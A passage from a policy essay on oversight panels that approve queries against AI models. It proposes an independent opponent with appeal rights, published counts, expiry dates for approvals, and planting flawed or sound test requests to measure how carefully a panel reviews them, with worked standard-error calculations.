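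A panel in this position would rely on whoever can explain the code, usually the applicant's own engineers. It would then be deferring again, by trusting a technical explanation. Adding a technical member would partly address this, as on the Dutch board, where the technical member helped notice risks that a service had left out, but one expert would offer little protection with 10,000 queries a year to review.

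### Opponents and appeals

A standing opponent who argued for the users would help the first panel most. She would read the code and the agency's reasons and could raise any issue she liked, whereas Congress has made it harder for amici to do so. Amici have won limited safeguards more often than large legal points, which suggests keeping expectations modest. But unlike an amicus in a case about one suspect, she could test a program on invented users without contacting a real one.

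The evaluator's panel would benefit from an opponent who argues against the laboratory's reasons for refusing queries. The laboratory should not choose or pay this person. Just Security proposed a watchdog with full-time members, because most members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board served part time and the board often lacked a quorum. By 2026 that board had only one member. The opponent is a weak safeguard if the government can leave the post empty, so a contract or law should bar the panel from deciding anything until the post is filled.

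The opponent also needs the right to appeal. The constitutional objection to a public advocate concerned American federal courts and would not apply to a panel created by contract or treaty. If both sides could appeal, errors would fall more evenly between them. In the earlier example of 200 legal questions, the government won 110 because nobody appealed its ten wrongful wins. An opponent who overturned half of those would reduce the total to 105. She could appeal only the errors she noticed, though, and an urgent search may not leave time for an appeal.

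### Counts and expiry dates

De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many AI models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If the reviewers failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send their powers back to the legislature for renewal. The renewal requirement matters because the government missed its deadline for publishing the March 2026 surveillance ruling and seems to have suffered no penalty.

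Outsiders would learn from counts how much work a panel does, but much less about how well it does it, as with the Dutch and British refusal rates. Counts also omit whatever the rules don't define as a query, such as the searches agents made with the filter tools. A panel could reduce this problem by publishing the enclave's own total of programs run. If that total exceeded the number of approvals, something would be wrong with the approvals or the definition of a query.

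Expiry dates force a fresh decision only if the approvals end too, and they did not end when Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. The lapse still gives critics some power. Banner and Backbone reports that Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged officials to get a renewal before January because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

For AI queries, the designers could do better by having the enclave reject any program whose approval has expired. The panel would then have to review every query still in use, including those it approved when it knew less. This suits the first two panels, but in a treaty an expiry date also lets a state leave without formally withdrawing, which may be a worse risk than an outdated approval.

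### Planting flawed requests

None of these measures shows whether a panel has become less careful. An independent inspector could find out by writing requests with a known flaw, such as a hidden line that looks up one person, and mixing them with the real ones. The share of flawed requests that the panel catches would measure its scrutiny directly, whereas approval rates also depend on how well applicants have learned to draft.

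Suppose the inspector plants 50 flawed requests a year. In the first year the panel catches 20 of them, or 40 per cent, and some years later it catches 12, or 24 per cent. The panel looks much worse, but with numbers this small luck could explain the fall. The usual measure of luck is the standard error of the difference between the two rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n is the number of requests planted each year, it is

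√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For 50 requests, the standard error of the difference is √(0.4 × 0.6/50 + 0.24 × 0.76/50) = 0.092, or about 9 percentage points. Statisticians usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and a fall of 16 points is only 1.7 standard errors.

| Flawed requests a year | Caught at first | Caught later | Standard error of the difference | Fall divided by standard error |
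|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 12 | 9.2 points | 1.7 |
| 200 | 80 | 48 | 4.6 points | 3.5 |

If the panel's care had not changed, a gap at least as large as the one in the first row would appear by chance about once in 12 comparisons, and one at least as large as that in the second row about once in 2,000. If the panel's true detection rate had dropped from 40 to 24 per cent, a test with 50 requests a year would reveal the decline about two times in five, and a test with 200 would reveal it more than nine times in ten.

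The inspector could instead combine four years of requests, at 50 a year, to get 200. But comparing two such periods takes eight years, longer than the maximum of seven that a judge can serve on the surveillance court.

For a panel that decides 10,000 queries a year, 200 false applications would be 2 per cent of the work. The surveillance court received 257 applications for traditional surveillance and searches in 2025, so 200 false ones would nearly double its caseload. Planting false sworn statements before federal judges would also probably require its own legislation. The method therefore suits panels with heavy workloads, which are also the most likely to drift toward deference.

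Planted queries need not endanger anyone, since the enclave can run them on invented data if the panel approves them by mistake. It is harder to keep the flaws equally difficult to spot from year to year. If the inspector gets better at hiding them, the panel will catch fewer even though it is just as careful. One solution is to write a large stock of flawed requests at the start and draw from it at random each year, without reusing any that the panel has caught or been told about. Panel members should know that some requests are tests, but neither they nor anyone who appears before them should know which.

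The evaluator's panel would most likely drift toward deferring to the laboratory by refusing sound tests. Planting flawed requests would not detect this, so the inspector should also plant sound requests that would embarrass the laboratory if they ran, and measure how many the panel refuses. The same arithmetic applies, so 200 of each kind would be a sensible minimum.

A treaty panel might see only a few dozen real requests a year, far too few to hide 200 false ones. A state that discovered a false request might also take it for an attempt at spying. The opposing state's scientists would have to find the flaws themselves, and they would have more reason to look than any inspector.
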